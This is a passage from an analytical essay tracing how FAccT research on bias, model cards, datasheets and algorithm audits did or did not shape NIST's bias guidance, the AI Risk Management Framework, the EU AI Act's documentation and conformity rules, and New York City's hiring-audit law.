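Selbst and colleagues advised designers to focus more on the process of building a system and to include the people around it in their analysis.

NIST reached a similar view three years later. Its Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), divided bias into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose rules and habits favour some groups, even if nobody intends to discriminate. Statistical and computational bias comes from faults in the data or the calculations, such as an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from errors in people's judgement, as when an employee trusts a computer's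 answer too readily.

These distinctions explain why a technical fix may fail. An employer can collect more balanced data on job applicants, but if its past managers promoted men more readily, a program trained on those promotions may still rate men higher. Even if the employer corrects this, recruiters may ignore the program's recommendations for some applicants and follow them for others.

NIST kept the statistical view of bias, quoting an international standard that defines bias as a deviation from the truth, but wrote that this view did not cover all the risks. It had invited comments on a 2021 draft until September of that year, and it added a section on the law in response.

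According to FedScoop, Special Publication 1270 was the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as sociotechnical. The timing and the argument are consistent with influence from FAT*, and the framing trap closely resembles NIST's warning against looking only at data and algorithms. But the word "sociotechnical" is weak evidence of this influence, because Selbst and colleagues took the concept from an older field, science and technology studies. Their 2019 paper also has no authors in common with the NIST document. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, later worked at OSTP.

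NIST also wanted to work towards a standard, which needs measures that different organisations can apply in the same way. Selbst and colleagues doubted that a formula could fully express fairness, so NIST could accept their warning about formalism only in part.

The sociotechnical view has since reached NIST's face recognition team. In the 2026 talk, Grother used the term for three facts about a search system: who is in the database, whom the operator searches for, and how often the algorithm confuses members of each group. Suppose a database contains 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. The chance of a false match is one in 100,000 for two members of A and one in 10 million for two members of B, and the algorithm never confuses A with B. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database, it should expect:

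- 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200 false matches for group A
- 1,000 × 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8 false matches for group B

The operator could reduce group A's total to 20 by searching for only 100 of its members, without changing the software. A test of the algorithm alone would not show this effect.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) turns this broad view of risk into advice for organisations. It groups the work into four functions:

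- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and train staff.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most, respond to them and plan for failures.

After mapping the risks, an organisation should decide whether to go ahead with the system. This partly addresses the solutionism trap, because the organisation may conclude that it should not use AI.

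The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the last of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". Under this heading, NIST repeats the three kinds of bias from Special Publication 1270 and warns that a system may produce balanced predictions for different groups and still be unfair, for example if disabled people cannot use it.

Most of the framework's structure came from sources other than FAccT research. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework and named fairness and bias among the subjects to cover. NIST had already organised its 2014 cybersecurity framework and 2020 privacy framework into broad functions with more detailed outcomes under each. It took its definition of risk from an international standard on risk management. It received about 400 sets of comments on its drafts from more than 240 organisations, including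 companies.

NIST knew independently of FAccT that software could work better for some people than for others. Elham Tabassi, who led work on the framework, had also co-written the agency's 2003 report on face recognition.

The framework has no reference list, so the absence of FAccT citations means little. Its companion, the Playbook, is more informative. It lists optional actions for organisations and further reading for each part of the framework.

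NIST's advice on reporting results by group could have come from FAccT research. *Gender Shades* reported errors for combinations of sex and skin type in 2018, and the next year the model card paper recommended such reporting for AI models in general. The framework itself only calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but the Playbook also suggests looking for differences across groups, within them and among "intersecting groups". The two papers explain this wording better than the older drug-trial rules do.

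The Playbook also lists the model card and datasheet papers as reading on documentation, so NIST staff knew the work. But it lists them alongside the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the models banks use, and banks had documented and checked their models long before FAT* existed. The evidence for FAccT's influence is therefore stronger for combined-group testing than for documentation in general.

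In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes 12 risks, including harmful bias and false information. Its references include a taxonomy of language-model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2022. It also draws on research into computer security, privacy and biological weapons, so FAccT was one of many sources.

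### What remains in late 2026

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This was part of the wider federal retreat from policies on algorithmic discrimination. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so the 2023 version remained in place.

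The instruction clearly affects the part of the Govern function that calls for organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. It does not explicitly require NIST to remove testing for harmful bias, so NIST could keep the advice on comparing error rates, though it might describe the purpose differently. In May 2026, NIST still presented Special Publication 1270 on its *AI Research* pages as a first step towards managing harmful bias.

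NIST is also working on a standard for documenting datasets and models. In 2025 it began a "zero drafts" project, in which it writes early text that private standards bodies can develop further. The subject closely matches that of datasheets and model cards, but a formal standard would reach companies through standards bodies rather than through the Playbook's reading list. It would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

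Much of the agency's newer work concerns security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NIST's cybersecurity centre has held working sessions in 2026 on applying the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI. It now calls the resulting guide the *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" short for "super intelligence".

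NIST has nevertheless continued to measure demographic gaps in face analysis. Its current tests of age-estimation software are closer to *Gender Shades* than its recognition tests are, because the software analyzes a single photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and gaps between groups were both shrinking in the newest algorithms.

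## Did FAccT's ideas on documentation and audits reach the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires companies to record much of the information found in model cards and datasheets, and one of its annexes uses the word "datasheets". But most of the Act's structure comes from EU product law. The Act also lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, although FAccT researchers had called for independent audits.

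### What the Act requires

A high-risk system is one with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or one that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops the system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Six sets of duties matter here, and the European Commission publishes the text of each online:

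- Data governance (*Article 10*): providers must manage where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and try to correct them.
- Technical documentation (*Article 11*): before release, providers must compile a file that lets the authorities assess whether the system complies.
- Instructions for deployers (*Article 13*): providers must state the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy and known risks.
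- Fundamental rights impact assessment (*Article 27*): some deployers must describe whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty falls on public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems.
- Conformity assessment (*Article 43*): providers must show that the system meets the legal requirements, either by checking it themselves or by involving an outside body.
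- General-purpose AI models (*Article 53*): providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content.

The contents of the technical files are in two annexes. *Annex IV*, also on the European Commission's site, covers high-risk systems, and *Annex XI* covers general-purpose models. They compare with the two research formats as follows:

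| Information | Model card or datasheet | Annex IV | Annex XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses to avoid | Yes | Only foreseeable risks | Through the acceptable use policy |
| Accuracy for separate groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy for combined groups | Yes | No | No |
| Origin and selection of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data cleaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent of people in the data | Yes | No | No |
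| Who maintains the dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Human oversight | No | Yes | No |
| Monitoring after release | No | Yes | No |
| Computing resources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy use | No | No | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | No | No | For models with systemic risk |

The overlap is largest for data and intended use. Annex XI also covers methods for detecting biased data, but it does not require providers to report how well the model works for different groups.

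Developers usually publish model cards, whereas the Annex IV file is for regulators and official assessors. The instructions under Article 13 are closer to a model card because they go to the organisation that will use the system, but they need to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the software is meant for use on particular groups, such as women or applicants over 50, its technical file must give its accuracy for those groups. The employer might not receive those figures. Annex IV also does not explicitly require a separate result for women over 50, the kind of combined result the model card proposal was designed to reveal.

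### The older model in product law

EU product law explains much of this. Since the 1980s, the EU has required manufacturers of goods such as toys and machines to show that their products meet essential safety requirements before they sell them. A 2008 decision set out standard procedures for lawmakers to reuse. In the simplest one, the manufacturer describes the design, analyses the risks, lists the technical standards it applied and keeps the test reports. It then does its own check of the product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

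Annex IV contains nearly all of these elements. It requires dated and signed test reports, a description of the risk management system, a list of standards and a copy of the declaration. Under Article 11, providers must combine the AI file with the one that existing product law requires. A maker of an AI-based medical device would therefore add material on training data and bias to a file it already had to compile.

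Lawyers have described the Act in similar terms. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duties on providers mainly serve the internal market, by letting companies sell AI systems across the EU under one set of rules. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for a different purpose, to show users where a model works badly.

Product law is a weaker explanation for the detailed questions about data. A traditional technical file for a machine does not cover labelling procedures or the origin of a training set. The drafters must have taken those questions from people who knew how machine learning works, though not necessarily from FAccT.

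### Traces of FAccT in the drafting

EU laws cite other laws and official opinions, not research papers, so any citations of FAccT would be in the preparatory documents. At least one of these, the Commission's February 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, cited *Gender Shades*, a paper in the first conference's proceedings, as evidence that face-analysis software could be biased. This helped make the case for regulation, but the Commission did not cite the paper in support of a particular documentation duty.

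When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it wrote that the duties themselves, the requirements for high-risk systems, came from a different source, the 2019 ethics guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group. The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and campaign groups. The accompanying impact assessment also drew on the guidelines. The group had called for developers to document their data and algorithms, and for internal and external auditors to be able to evaluate the systems. Those recommendations may have drawn on FAccT research, general auditing principles or both.

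The word "datasheets" is better evidence. The 2021 draft of Annex IV already provided for "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". Gebru and colleagues had borrowed the term from the electronics industry, where a datasheet describes a component. Applying it to training data was unusual before their 2018 draft, so the drafters of Annex IV probably knew the proposal or something based on it. However, the drafters did not copy the proposal's questions about consent and maintenance, and datasheets did not originate at FAccT.

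Article 10 also tells providers to look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which could reflect work presented at FAccT. Ensign and colleagues had described this problem at the first FAT*, in their model of police patrols that kept returning to the same area. But engineers have studied feedback loops for much longer, and by 2021 the policing example was well known outside the conference.

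The impact assessment has a more direct link to FAccT researchers. In 2019 the European Parliament's research service published *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency*, whose authors included Rashida Richardson, later an adviser at OSTP, and Dillon Reisman. Both worked at the time at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. The study recommended impact assessments for algorithms in the public sector. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act did not include such a requirement, but the Parliament added one in 2023.

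The Parliament had other reasons to require fundamental rights impact assessments. More than 150 academics signed an appeal for them in September 2023, and human rights groups campaigned for them. European data-protection law already required a similar document. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) treats the new duty as part of a "genre" of impact assessments. The study makes some FAccT influence plausible, but it does not show that the Act would have lacked the duty without that influence.

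In 2023, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, compared model cards, datasheets and other documentation formats with the draft Act. Their work shows that the Commission's scientists took the formats seriously as aids to compliance, but it came too late to have influenced the 2021 draft.

### Who checks the system?

FAccT had less success with audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, FAccT 2022) surveyed algorithm auditors. The researchers identified 438 individuals and 189 organisations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed 10 leading practitioners. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, and that auditors disclose their main findings. They also wanted auditors to involve the people most likely to be harmed, and wanted someone to evaluate the auditors.

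The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, employment and law enforcement, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, then examine its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies.

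The eighth area is biometrics, where a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often involve a notified body too.

In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) draws on work by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues to divide accountability into three parts: someone provides information about a system, someone else judges it, and consequences follow. He explains that a developer that does all three has a conflict of interest, and that the public cannot see how it reached its decision.

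This criticism applies only partly to the Act. Providers must meet legal requirements, whereas the internal auditors in Raji and colleagues' procedure checked products against the company's own principles. Regulators can demand the file and fine a company that breaks the rules. But they would normally look at the file after the system is on sale, and nobody outside the company has to approve it first.

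The Commission had a practical reason for this choice, writing in 2021 that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. There might have been too few qualified assessors. Article 43 lets the Commission require outside assessment in the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. EU lawmakers did require independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines in the Digital Services Act, passed in 2022.

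### New York's audit law

New York City tried the approach FAccT researchers preferred. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of certain software used in hiring and promotion. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Employers must publish a summary and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, presented at FAccT in 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

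The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to publish anything, so an outsider cannot tell a lawful exemption from a violation. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

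The study suggests that an audit mandate achieves little if companies can quietly decide it does not apply to them. It provides less evidence about the value of the audits that took place. The law does not require an employer to stop using software with poor audit results, so even full compliance would mainly have produced information.

The EU has a similar exemption but makes its use easier to check. A provider can decide that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can request the assessment. An investigator in Europe would therefore have a list of companies that claimed the exemption, which the students in New York lacked.

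### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their use, so it had no specific rules for models that could serve many purposes. National governments proposed such rules in late 2022, and ChatGPT's popularity made the subject urgent.

FAccT researchers had already criticised such models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, FAccT 2021) argued that text scraped from the internet overrepresents some people's views, however much of it a company collects. Reddit was one source of links for training data, for example, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Crude filters can make this worse. A developer that deletes every page containing certain sexual words may also delete pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves.

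Bender and colleagues warned that developers were building up "documentation debt" by creating datasets too large to document afterwards. They advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect no more data than they could document. They also argued that developers should consider how much energy training uses, since the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit from the models.

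In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief, supported by Gebru and Sarah Myers West among others, calling on the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act. They argued that many risks arise when a developer chooses the data and trains the model, before any customer adapts it. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot correct biases in data it has never seen. The brief therefore opposed letting developers pass on responsibility through a legal disclaimer and warned against narrow tests that would become a box-ticking exercise.

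The final Act partly reflects these arguments. Annex XI requires providers to describe the origin and selection of their data, their methods for detecting bias, the computing power used in training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Recital 101 justifies the documentation on the grounds that companies building on a model need to understand it. But the Act does not require developers to limit their datasets to what they can document, and providers have to give the energy figure to the authorities only on request.

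Several other groups wanted similar rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, had campaigned since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Copyright holders pressed for disclosure of training data, which helps explain why the public summary is in the same article as a duty to respect copyright. Energy reporting also suited the EU's climate policy. Emma Strubell and colleagues presented the best-known early estimates of training emissions at a language-technology conference in 2019.

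Companies argued for lighter regulation. OpenAI said in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models, while the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were lobbying against such rules. The three governments instead proposed codes of conduct that would require developers to publish model cards.

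This proposal is the clearest use of a FAccT idea in the negotiations, and its supporters offered it as an alternative to stricter regulation. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to make documentation binding and to require evaluation and other safety measures for models that pose systemic risk. Most open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation but still need a public summary of their training content.

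### The Code of Practice and new templates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help companies meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns Annex XI into fields to fill in. On its *Energy and resource efficiency* page, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points providers to the form for recording energy consumption.

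The form looks much like a long model card. The main difference is that it specifies which items are for the authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. The Code encourages model providers to consider making the information public but does not require it.

A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only following a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, can do that. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reported that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

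Model cards and datasheets are also influencing how companies prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) built on both formats to create three linked templates, for data, models and complete applications. The researchers, several of whom worked for companies such as Volkswagen and Zalando, tested the application template on a system that monitors safety on construction sites.

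Lucaj and colleagues called datasheets a de facto standard, but found that no existing format fully met the Act's requirements. A model card, for example, describes a model at one point in time, whereas the Act also covers the surrounding system and its monitoring after release. The templates from Lucaj and colleagues are good evidence that FAccT's ideas are useful for complying with the Act, but aren't evidence that those ideas shaped it.

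### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Companies do not yet have to follow the main rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cooley reported that this amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring.
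- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Late standards were one of the main reasons. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025. European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management, with the rest still in development. If the others are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, makers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

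The delay also affects systems already on sale. A provider that launches a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring program released in November 2027 could stay on the market without an Annex IV file.

The European Parliament and Council left most of the documentation duties intact. They let somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation that the original Act allowed for small and medium-sized ones, and let deployers reuse parts of a data-protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. They also made it easier to test for bias. Companies often need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to compare results between groups, and EU privacy law restricts its use. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems.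 The amended version extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, with strict safeguards, but does not require the newly covered companies to run the tests.

Some critics wanted larger cuts. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".
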